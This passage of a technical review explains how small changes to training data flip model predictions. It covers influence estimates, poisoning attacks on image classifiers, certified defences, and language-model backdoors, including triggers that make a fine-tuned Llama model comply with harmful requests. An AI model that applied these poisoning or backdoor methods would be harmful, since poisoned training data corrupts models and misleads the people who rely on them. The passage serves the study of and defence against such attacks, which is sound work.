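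Part of the trouble is that the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a training token, so the tokens the model has learned best contribute very little. The factor 1 − *p* also appears in logistic regression. Yu and colleagues removed it by using the loss −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, because averaging over the whole document hid the effect of the few words that stated the fact. In one test, the two changes together raised a simple method's success rate from 1% to 100%.

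A low score for a repeated document may be correct. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may change nothing, just as removing one "turgid" review left the word's weight strongly negative. But a search for a flip set has to find the whole group of documents.

Yu and colleagues also checked the rankings on an existing set of factual questions. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds, and measured how much accuracy fell. For the largest removals, the new loss function increased the drop from 8% to 40% with TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% with EK-FAC. Accuracy falls only if some answers change from right to wrong, so the removals must have flipped answers. But the drop is an average over questions, so it does not give the flip-set size for any one answer.

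### Fine-tuning on a few biased examples

Panda and colleagues tested their f-INE method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written responses. One biased example pairs a request for two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives with a response that names two and adds that critics consider them more about appearances than real change.

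They tested the fine-tuned model with ten two-choice questions per topic, such as whether people generally criticise or praise Biden's economic policies. Negative answers increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with a model fine-tuned on the original LIMA data. If these are percentage points, they correspond to four and six of the ten questions. The biased examples as a group can therefore flip answers, but the comparison doesn't show how few of them would be enough.

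The researchers then ranked all the training examples by estimated influence on the test questions. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased Biden examples, compared with 44% for an older method called LESS and 20% expected from random selection. LESS averages the similarity between training and test gradients over the course of training, so it can miss an example that has a strong influence only at certain points. LESS missed a faintly negative story about Biden's childhood, which f-INE placed in the top 10%.

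Panda and colleagues did not retrain the model without the examples that f-INE flagged, so their experiment does not show whether removing them would undo the bias. Deleting the top fifth would remove around 200 examples, most of them harmless, and could leave almost 20 of the biased Biden examples in place.

A ranking from a single run can also mislead. *Small edits, large models* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate the influence of 72 documents on the same Llama model. It repeats the calculation with several seeds because a pilot experiment suggested that scores from one seed can contain noise that the method's own checks do not reveal.

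### Deleting or rewriting responses

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often four open models of one to seven billion parameters declined to answer questions with no known answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on this behaviour and selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses, and fine-tuned the model again with the data in the same order.

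Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the estimate. Rewriting the responses changed the behaviour in the intended direction in all four models.

They found the same contrast in OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher is better. The model scored 0.841 without any changes to the data.

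| Change to the selected examples | Most supportive of refusal | Most opposed to refusal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Response rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Response rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

According to the estimates, deleting supportive examples should have lowered the score and deleting opposed ones should have raised it, but both deletions gave the same result. Doubling the weights had the opposite of the predicted effect. Rewriting the responses in supportive examples to comply cut the score in half. Doing the same to randomly selected examples produced about half of that drop, so the new responses mattered as well as the selection.

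Flipping a classifier's prediction also took far fewer examples when they were relabelled rather than removed, probably for the same reasons. But Luo and colleagues report rates over many questions, and 2.5% of a fine-tuning set is usually more than a handful of examples.

A few examples can have a large effect if they are repeated during training. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) tests 1,320 new texts, one at a time, for *priming*, in which a text's keyword becomes more likely to appear in other contexts. Each text took one of the eight places in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, making up an eighth of the data in that period. Speck and Shepard's texts, by comparison, filled one row in 256 and appeared only once. An effect at the higher exposure is therefore weak evidence about a document that appears only once in pretraining.

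### Examples in the prompt

A prompt might contain ten labeled film reviews, followed by an eleventh for the model to classify. If removing one of the ten changes the answer, the result resembles a flip caused by a change in training data, but the model itself stays the same and the effect is limited to that prompt.

Changes to the examples in a prompt are easy to test, because each requires only another run of the model. There are 1,023 ways to remove one or more of ten examples, so an analyst can try them all and find the smallest set whose removal flips the prediction, instead of only an upper bound on its size.

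Alparslan tested tabular foundation models, which also learn from examples in their input. A single wrongly labelled copy of the test case flipped more than half of their correct predictions. The rate for language models could be quite different, because they learned a great deal about film reviews in pretraining, and that may outweigh one wrong label.

### Votes that change a leaderboard

A few data points can also change which language model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site's ranking gives each model *i* a score *θ*<sub>i</sub>, fitted so that the probability of model *i* beating model *j* is

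1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *θ*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

The scores come from a form of logistic regression, so Huang and colleagues could use influence functions to find the votes that most affected the gap between two models. They then dropped those votes and refitted the scores.

Dropping 2 of 57,477 votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. The version that moved up had lost both votes to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets are very improbable under the fitted scores, so these votes have large gradients. The two versions' scores were presumably also very close.

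| Leaderboard | Votes dropped to change the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These numbers are upper bounds, since the search may miss smaller sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is harder to change because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so a wider gap between the top two could be part of the reason.

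Dropping the votes flips a ranking, but both versions of GPT-4 would respond to every prompt as before because nobody retrained them. Developers use the same formula to train *reward models*, which score responses during fine-tuning, so a few votes might affect a language model's answers that way, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Single answers of the largest models

There is very little direct evidence on how a few training examples affect individual answers from frontier models, the most capable ones available. None of the retraining experiments described here used a model with more than eight billion parameters, and Grosse and colleagues' results for a 52-billion-parameter model are estimates. Outside researchers usually cannot run such experiments on commercial models because they have neither the training data nor the parameters.

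Developers generally train a frontier model only once, so they cannot measure how much its answers vary between seeds. MAGIC avoids this problem by following one particular training run, and it worked well when Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model. But Lee and colleagues point out that over thousands of pretraining steps, the calculation produces numbers too large for a computer to represent. They add that corrected scores still have to be checked by retraining.

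Removing one document may make no difference to a model's answer to a common question, because hundreds of others may support it, but the answer to a question about an obscure person may depend on a single page, much as the classification of some test images in Feldman and Zhang's experiments depended on one training photograph. None of these experiments measured how many of a frontier model's answers are of each kind.

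## How does data poisoning exploit this sensitivity?

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker alters part of a training set so that the trained model gives a chosen answer on one test case. The attacker does not alter the test case itself. Accuracy on other cases hardly changes, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the attack.

### Two nested problems

The attacker chooses the data, and the learner then trains on them without knowing about the changes. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simpler notation, the attacker looks for the altered training set *D* that minimises

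*L*((*x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*\*), *θ*(*D*))

where *θ*(*D*) stands for the parameters that minimise the average loss over *D*. Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the test case and *y*\* is the class that the attacker wants for it. The attacker also has to stay within certain limits. A typical rule is to alter at most 1% of the training images and to change no colour value by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

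Finding a flip set is the same kind of problem as data poisoning, except that the only permitted change is removing or relabelling examples. Few attackers can delete other people's data. It is easier to add new examples, for instance by leaving images on the web for a data-collection program to find. Attackers also usually want to change the prediction to one particular class, whereas a change to any other class counts as a flip.

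Choosing *D* is hard because its effect appears only after training. For a deep network, computing the exact derivative of that effect means working backwards through the whole training run, which Geiping and colleagues considered intractable in 2020. MAGIC has since done this for fairly short runs, but only for a single run with known randomness, and an attacker usually knows neither the learner's seed nor the order of the examples. Attacks on neural networks therefore rely on approximations.

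### Which change would move the test case most

The gradient behind influence functions can also estimate the effect of altering a training input. As with relabelling, what matters is the difference between the gradients of the old and new versions of the example. For a small change *δ* to the input of example *i*, this difference is about *M*<sub>i</sub>*δ*, where the matrix *M*<sub>i</sub> describes how the example's gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> responds to each input value. The test score then changes by

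Δ*s* ≈ −(1/*N*) ∇*s*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *M*<sub>i</sub> *δ*

Multiplying the terms in front of *δ* gives a list of numbers *a*<sub>j</sub>, one for each colour value in the training image. Each number is an estimate of how much the test score would change if that colour value rose by one unit.

If an attacker can change each value by at most *c* and choose the direction of each change, the largest possible effect is *c* times the sum of the sizes of all the *a*<sub>j</sub>. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the *a*<sub>j</sub> are equally large, a deliberate change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, moves the score about √3,072, or 55, times as far as a typical random one. A change too small to see can therefore have a considerable effect.

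The gradient estimate is reliable only for small changes. In the earlier example, a line was fitted to three points at *x* = 1 and a distant one at *x* = 4. By this estimate, the prediction flips if one of the nearby points moves outwards by 0.9 or the distant point moves inwards by 1.7. The actual distance is just over 1 in both cases.

### Koh and Liang's altered images

Koh and Liang used this gradient to attack a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They built the classifier from Inception v3, an image network already trained on other data, by retraining only its top layer on 900 images of each animal. This is equivalent to training a logistic regression on the features that the rest of the network computes.

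The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of those 591, Koh and Liang tried to flip the prediction by slightly altering one or more of the 1,800 training images, using a different altered training set each time.

| Training images altered | Test predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% (335 of 591) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | 99.8% (590 of 591) |

One alteration could also affect several predictions. Koh and Liang targeted 30 photographs of the same dog in various poses and places, and changing a single training image flipped the model's predictions on 16 of them.

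Koh and Liang give several reasons why such small changes worked. Measured in pixels, the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but measured in the network's features, they moved by about the full average distance. The changes also pushed the model in directions that the other training images did little to constrain, so Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more data. The best images to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled, such as one that showed both a dog and a fish, because a poorly fitted example has a large gradient.

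These success rates come from favourable conditions. The attacker knew the training data and the network, and retraining only the top layer makes the objective convex, the case in which influence estimates work best. The changes were also too small to alter an image's 8-bit representation, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them. The experiment shows how sensitive the predictions were, but an outsider could not have carried out this version of the attack by posting normal image files.

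### Changing labels, adding examples and altering images

Relabelling is a strong attack when the attacker controls the labels. Adding the test case itself with the wrong label can be even stronger, as Alparslan found with tabular foundation models. However, someone who checks the data may notice a wrong label.

*Clean-label* attacks avoid this risk by making small changes to images whose labels still look correct to a person. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced feature collision, in which a training image looks like one class to a person but has nearly the same internal features in the network as the targeted test image. Adding one such image was enough to control a prediction when only part of a pretrained network was retrained, but the attack took about 50 images when the whole network was trained.

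Feature collision depends on the network's features staying much the same during training. A network that starts from random parameters learns new features, so the collision may disappear. Geiping and colleagues therefore used gradients instead. Training on a copy of the test case labelled with the attacker's class would push the model towards that class throughout training, so they altered correctly labelled images until their combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the copy's. They proved that if the directions stay close enough and the training steps are small enough, each step also makes the attacker's class more likely for the test case. Nothing guarantees that the directions stay close when a new network starts from different parameters, so they checked this in practice.

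On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, a data poisoning attack succeeded 80% of the time after altering 0.05% of the training images, which is more than 500 images.

| Change to the training data | What was trained | Size of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling (Ilyas and colleagues) | Whole image network | 35 of 50,000 images for each test image | Half of the test images flipped |
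| Wrongly labelled copy of the test case (Alparslan) | Nothing; TabPFN reads the data as input | 1 row of at most 2,400 | 65% of correct predictions flipped |
| Added image with a correct label (*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*) | Part of a pretrained network | 1 image | Enough to control a prediction |
| Altered images with correct labels (Koh and Liang) | Top layer of a pretrained network | 1 of 1,800 images | 57% of correct predictions flipped |
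| Altered images with correct labels (Geiping and colleagues) | Whole network, from random parameters | 0.05% of over a million images | 80% of attacks succeeded |

The rows differ in data, model and attacker's knowledge, so they can't be strictly ranked. Still, most of the network stayed unchanged in both attacks that needed only one correctly labeled image.

### The same attacks under common conditions

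Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, suspected that differences in test conditions made published attacks look stronger than they were. They recreated the original experiments, got similarly high success rates, and then changed one condition at a time. The success rate of the feature collision attack fell from 92% to 51% when the learner used a standard training method and randomly flipped and cropped the images. The attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against a type of network that the attacker had not seen, and only 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored the test image. The mirroring result suggests that an attack on one photograph may fail on another photograph of the same object.

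Some "clean" images were also visibly distorted. One altered cat was unrecognisable.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that gave every attack the same limits, including a maximum change of 8 steps per colour value, and used randomly chosen test images. The attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images when the model was trained from random parameters, and 25 of 2,500 when only the last layer was retrained. The table includes convex polytope, an attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) that surrounds the test image with several altered images in feature space, and a later variant called bullseye polytope. Gradient matching is the method from *Witches' Brew*.

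| Attack | Original conditions, recreated | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unknown network | Whole network trained from random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not recreated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not recreated | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

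Rates around 1% may not be due to the attack. A network that gets 7% of its test images wrong would put a random image into any particular wrong class about 0.8% of the time anyway.

The benchmark still shows that poisoning can do harm. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, even when the network started from random parameters. Geiping and colleagues also got success rates above 26% when they ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark themselves. Their basic attack averaged 30% across three types of network, but only 8% on the type least like the network they had used to prepare the images. Preparing the images with all three types raised the average to 41%.

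The benchmark results also give reason to doubt the common practice of describing attacks by the percentage of data altered. When Schwarzschild and colleagues altered 1% of the images in training sets of different sizes, success rates varied widely, with no consistent trend.

### Easy and hard targets

Poisoning attacks succeed much more often on some test cases than on others, and an average success rate hides this. *MetaPoison* (2020) found that success depended more on the particular test image than on the pair of classes. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured these differences for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images altered. They tried to get each of 100 plane photographs misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and retrained the model eight times per attack. The average success rate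 was 79%. About 59% of the attacks worked every time, but 17% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

Xu and colleagues found a way to partly predict which test images are vulnerable without running an attack. They trained 100 networks on unaltered data and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly, counting every pass through the data and not only the last. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the plane images that the networks classified correctly most often, compared with 94% on those they classified correctly least often.

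Part of this gap is not evidence of flips, because clean networks already misclassified some of the least steady images, and an attack on those might only replace one wrong class with another. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison, which used two groups of plane images that the trained network classified correctly with over 99% confidence on average. Attacks meant to make the network classify them as birds succeeded 47% of the time in the group that was steadier during training and 91% of the time in the other. The less steady group had slightly higher final confidence, so high confidence at the end of training did not protect it.

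The steadiness of a prediction's history is still only a rough guide to how easily poisoning can change it. Across 200 randomly chosen images of planes, steadiness had a correlation of −0.14 with the success of the gradient matching attack and −0.51 with that of the bullseye polytope attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the steadiest images were sometimes easier to attack than the least steady ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which left the networks poorly trained.

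These success rates are not comparable with the benchmark's much lower 26%, because the attacker in Xu and colleagues' experiments knows the type of network and how the learner will train it. The 26% is an average over three types of network, and the benchmark's attacker has access to only one of them.

Recent work has also returned to influence functions as a way to design attacks. Luo and colleagues describe Infusion, a 2026 method that uses them to select and edit existing training examples. They report that it changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and that its effects on language models faded with longer training.

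### Trigger phrases in language models

A *backdoor* attack teaches a model to respond in a particular way when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. An attack on an ordinary prediction, by contrast, changes the model's answer to a given question without needing a trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest poisoning experiment on pretraining. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models, as is common practice. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, and trained 72 models in total, with three seeds for each setting.

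To measure the attack's success, they compared the *perplexity* (unpredictability) of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

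"Near-constant" is a fair description of these results, though the experiment measured the required number only coarsely. The number lies between 100 and 250, so it could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest, even though 250 was enough at every size. A large increase is less likely, however, because the strength of the effect was also similar at all sizes. The experiment does not establish whether the same holds for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

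Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service.

Clean data probably dilute a backdoor so little because they hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them rarely corrects the model's response to it. If thousands of documents support the answer to a common question, however, an attacker has to outweigh them, and more clean data can add to that support. The result therefore does not imply that 250 documents could change a language model's answer to such a question.

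*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, depending on the kind of clean data. In its experiments, models learned to respond in German when the clean examples were sequences of numbers. This happened less often when general instructions were mixed in, and never when the clean examples were all general instructions.

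Backdoors may also fade with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain a model on clean text, a trigger that switched its output from English to German gradually became less effective. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

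Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded, but in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, two backdoor attacks on image networks trained from random parameters worked in only 1% and 3% of trials. Those attackers had to hide the trigger in slightly altered images with correct labels, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents openly contained both the trigger and the gibberish.

Changes to training data can also affect a language model without a trigger. *Small edits, large models* found that 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers measurably shifted models' behaviour on the topics of the edits. This is closer to influencing ordinary answers than a trigger-based attack is, although such a shift need not flip any particular answer, and the volunteers were not trying to poison a model.

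### Accidental fragility and deliberate attack

If a prediction flips when a few training examples change by accident, an attacker who can make the same changes can flip it too. A small flip set therefore means the prediction is vulnerable to someone with full access to the data. It is weaker evidence of vulnerability to outsiders, who usually can't remove or relabel existing examples and may not know the rest of the training set or the type of network. In the benchmark, the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack fell from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker did not know the network.

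A prediction that an attack can flip may still be stable under ordinary changes to the training data. Ten altered training images were enough to flip almost any of Koh and Liang's test predictions, but the attacker chose every change to push the prediction in the same direction. Random errors of that size would almost never all push the same way. A model with a backdoor may also give steady answers to everyone who doesn't use the trigger.

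Stability under ordinary retraining gives a prediction only a little protection against poisoning. Even among the plane images that networks trained on clean data classified most consistently, nearly half of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' main comparison succeeded. A prediction can also be unsafe when every known attack on it fails. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the older attacks on networks trained from random parameters succeeded less than 3% of the time, but gradient matching later reached 26% with the same number of altered images. Only a certificate, which covers every change to the training data up to a stated size, can rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet.

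## Can it be proved that a prediction will not flip?

For some models, it can be proved that a prediction will not flip under any changes to the training data up to a stated number. Such a proof, called a certificate, gives a lower bound on the flip-set size, and a successful search gives an upper bound. If a certificate shows that removing any 10 or fewer examples leaves the prediction unchanged, and a search finds 40 examples whose removal flips it, the flip-set size is between 11 and 40. A certified size of zero means only that the method failed to prove anything, so the prediction may still be very hard to flip.

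The stability bounds for regularised kernel models can certify that a prediction will not flip, but they don't extend to ordinary neural networks. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) instead built a classifier whose predictions are easy to certify.

### A vote among separately trained networks

Their method has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of *k* parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
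2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Take a vote of the networks on the test case. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part of the training data, so it can change only one network's vote, whereas in bagging it could change most of the votes.

The guarantee fails if anything else connects the parts. For example, if the rule assigned examples by their position in the list, one added example could move all the later ones to different parts. Levine and Feizi also sorted the examples in each part before training, fixed each network's random seed, and rescaled the images in each part separately.

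Suppose 50 networks vote 36 to 14 for "positive". At worst, each change to the data moves one vote from "positive" to "negative", which reduces the lead of 22 by two. After ten changes the vote is still at least 26 to 24. Eleven changes can produce a tie at 25 to 25, and twelve can flip the prediction whichever class wins ties. The certified size is therefore 11 if "positive" wins ties and 10 if it doesn't. In general, it is

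(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the runner-up is the class that gives the smallest result.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts, and two networks' votes could then change. A certified size of 10 therefore covers only five replaced examples or five altered images.

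### What the guarantee costs

Using more parts gives more votes and raises the upper limit on the certified size, which is *k*/2, but it leaves each network less data to learn from. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results, including some for German traffic signs. The median certified size is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified.

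| Dataset | Changes covered | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Additions and removals | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | Additions and removals | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and removals | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and removals | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and removals | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
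| Traffic signs | Additions and removals | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relabelling only | 50 | 89% | 91% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relabelling only | 1,000 | 76% | 89% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Relabelling only | 400 | 84% | 96% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, covering both additions and removals lowers accuracy considerably. With 50 parts, each network sees about 1,000 images, and the vote is right 70% of the time. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images were right about 93% of the time. Those networks were of a different type, but the smaller training sets probably account for most of the difference. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, so the vote stays accurate even with 3,000 parts of about 20 images each.

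The certificates for relabelling are much larger because they rest on an extra assumption, that nobody has tampered with the images. This let Levine and Feizi learn features from all the images without labels and divide only the labels among the parts. They then trained a small classifier for each part on the shared features, which takes few labels. A relabelled example also stays in its part, so it counts as one change.

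### Later improvements to the vote

*Finite Aggregation*, described in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), divides the data into smaller parts and trains each model on several of them. One added example reaches several models, but the attacker can't choose them freely. An example that reaches a model whose prediction is easy to flip also reaches others whose predictions may not be. Other variants, such as the bagging discussed in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), use random subsets, and their guarantees hold only with high probability.

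There may be little room for further improvement of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require *n* clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of *N* can tolerate is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. If 1,000 examples are enough to learn a task, a set of 50,000 can train 50 accurate networks, whose vote can withstand up to about 25 changes. If the conjecture is true and the networks learn from as few examples as any method could, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The paper proves the conjecture only in particular cases.

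Partition voting also works for generated text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses it to certify an AI agent's choice of tools when up to 0.5% of the training data is poisoned. In tests with backdoor attacks, dividing the data reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

### Exact ranges for linear models

For label errors in least squares, the exact worst case is easy to compute, so no vote is necessary. The score on a test case is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. Changing a label therefore moves the score by the same amount whatever happens to the other labels. The effect of removing a training example, however, depends on which others are removed, so adding up the separate effects can mislead a search.

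Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use this to ask what a model might have predicted if its training labels had been recorded differently. They treat the actual dataset as one of many that could plausibly have been collected. An analyst specifies whose labels may be wrong, how many of them, and by how much. The algorithm multiplies each label's largest permitted change by its weight in the prediction, then adds up the largest effects in each direction, up to the permitted number of labels. This gives the highest and lowest scores that any permitted dataset could produce. If both are on the same side of the decision threshold, the prediction cannot flip. Otherwise, the algorithm has found a set of label changes that flips it.

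In an invented example, a model proposes a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If discrimination may have reduced each woman's recorded salary in the training data by up to $10,000, the model could have proposed anything from $68,000 to $83,000.

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to mortgage decisions, to census data on who earns more than $50,000, and to handwritten 1s and 7s. The table gives the share of test predictions that no permitted set of label errors can flip.

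| Training labels that may be wrong | Mortgages | Income | 1s and 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.25% | 88.1% | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

Because these results are exact, every prediction that was not proved stable can flip. For about half the income predictions, relabelling a particular 1% of the training examples would flip the prediction, and the examples to relabel differ from person to person.

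How many predictions are safe depends heavily on which errors the analyst considers possible. No prediction is safe if any 12% of the income labels may be wrong, but more than 60% are safe if the errors affect only White people recorded as high earners. Stronger regularisation also made more predictions safe, but it reduced accuracy somewhat. In four of the five US states that Meyer and colleagues compared, predictions for men were consistently safer than those for women.

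### Very wide neural networks

A neural network's score is not a fixed weighted sum of its training labels, but a very wide network behaves in a similarly simple way. As the layers get wider, training the network becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel model. The kernel, known as the *neural tangent kernel*, counts two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's parameters affect its output on both in similar ways:

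*Q*<sub>ij</sub> = E[∇*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) · ∇*f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>)]

Here *f* is the network's output, ∇ is the gradient with respect to its parameters, and E is the average over random initialisations. An infinitely wide network trained with the loss of a support vector machine gives the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) used this equivalence to derive the first exact certificate for neural networks against poisoning. An earlier paper, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), had covered altered inputs, but its bounds were not exact. The new method takes the known conditions that a support vector machine's solution must satisfy and writes them as constraints, so that one optimisation problem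 covers both the attacker's choice of labels and the training that follows. If the lowest score that a solver can reach under these constraints is still on the original side of the threshold, the attacker cannot flip the prediction.

One study tested networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. In one such dataset, only 20 nodes had labels. After the worst possible relabelling of one of them, 79% of the most robust network's predictions were both correct and safe from flipping, compared with 23% for a network that ignored the links. Relabelling four of the 20 was enough to flip any prediction.

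In that result, the attacker can pick different labels for each test case, and the relabelling that flips one prediction may leave another unchanged. In practice, a developer usually trains a model once and uses it for everyone, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many predictions a single altered training set could flip. With four relabelled nodes, more than 40% of the predictions stayed the same in every graph network they compared.

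The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so the method works only for up to a few hundred. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, removed this limit for strongly regularised models. If the regularisation is strong enough, every training example gets the same weight in the support vector machine, whatever the labels. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is then the sign of

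Σ<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> *Q*<sub>ti</sub>

where *Q*<sub>ti</sub> is the similarity of training example *i* to the test case. This is a vote of the whole training set, weighted by similarity. The best attack is to reverse the labels that contribute most to the winning side. If the sum is 9 and the largest contributions are 3, 2 and 1, reversing the first label lowers the sum by 6 and reversing the second lowers it by 4. Two relabelled examples therefore flip the prediction, and one cannot.

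With this method, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some CIFAR-10 predictions when 1,000 labels, or 2% of the labels, were wrong. Levine and Feizi's vote with 1,000 parts cannot certify any prediction when more than 500 are wrong.

The neural network certified for CIFAR-10, however, is effectively a linear model of features that another network had learned without labels, because its one hidden layer has no non-linear step. The certificate is also exact only for an infinitely wide network. The output of a finite network whose narrowest layer has *w* units differs from that of the infinitely wide one by an amount that, with high probability, shrinks roughly as (ln *w*)/√*w*, so a certified prediction very close to the threshold might still flip.

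Exact certificates for single models can also improve partition voting. Levine and Feizi's calculation assumes that one relabelled example can overturn a network's vote, though most networks probably require more. Suppose certificates show that, in the 36 to 14 vote, overturning any of the 36 networks takes at least four relabelled examples. A tie requires 11 of them to switch, which takes at least 44 relabelled examples, so the certified size is 43 even if "negative" wins ties.

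Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated the smallest change to the training data that could alter the result when some networks need more changes than others. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median certified size of 219, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts with the same type of model. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts gave 82. Training hundreds of networks is therefore not always worthwhile. But 219 is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported for CIFAR-10 with another type of classifier, so the choice of classifier can matter more than the improved calculation.

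### Bounding an ordinary training run

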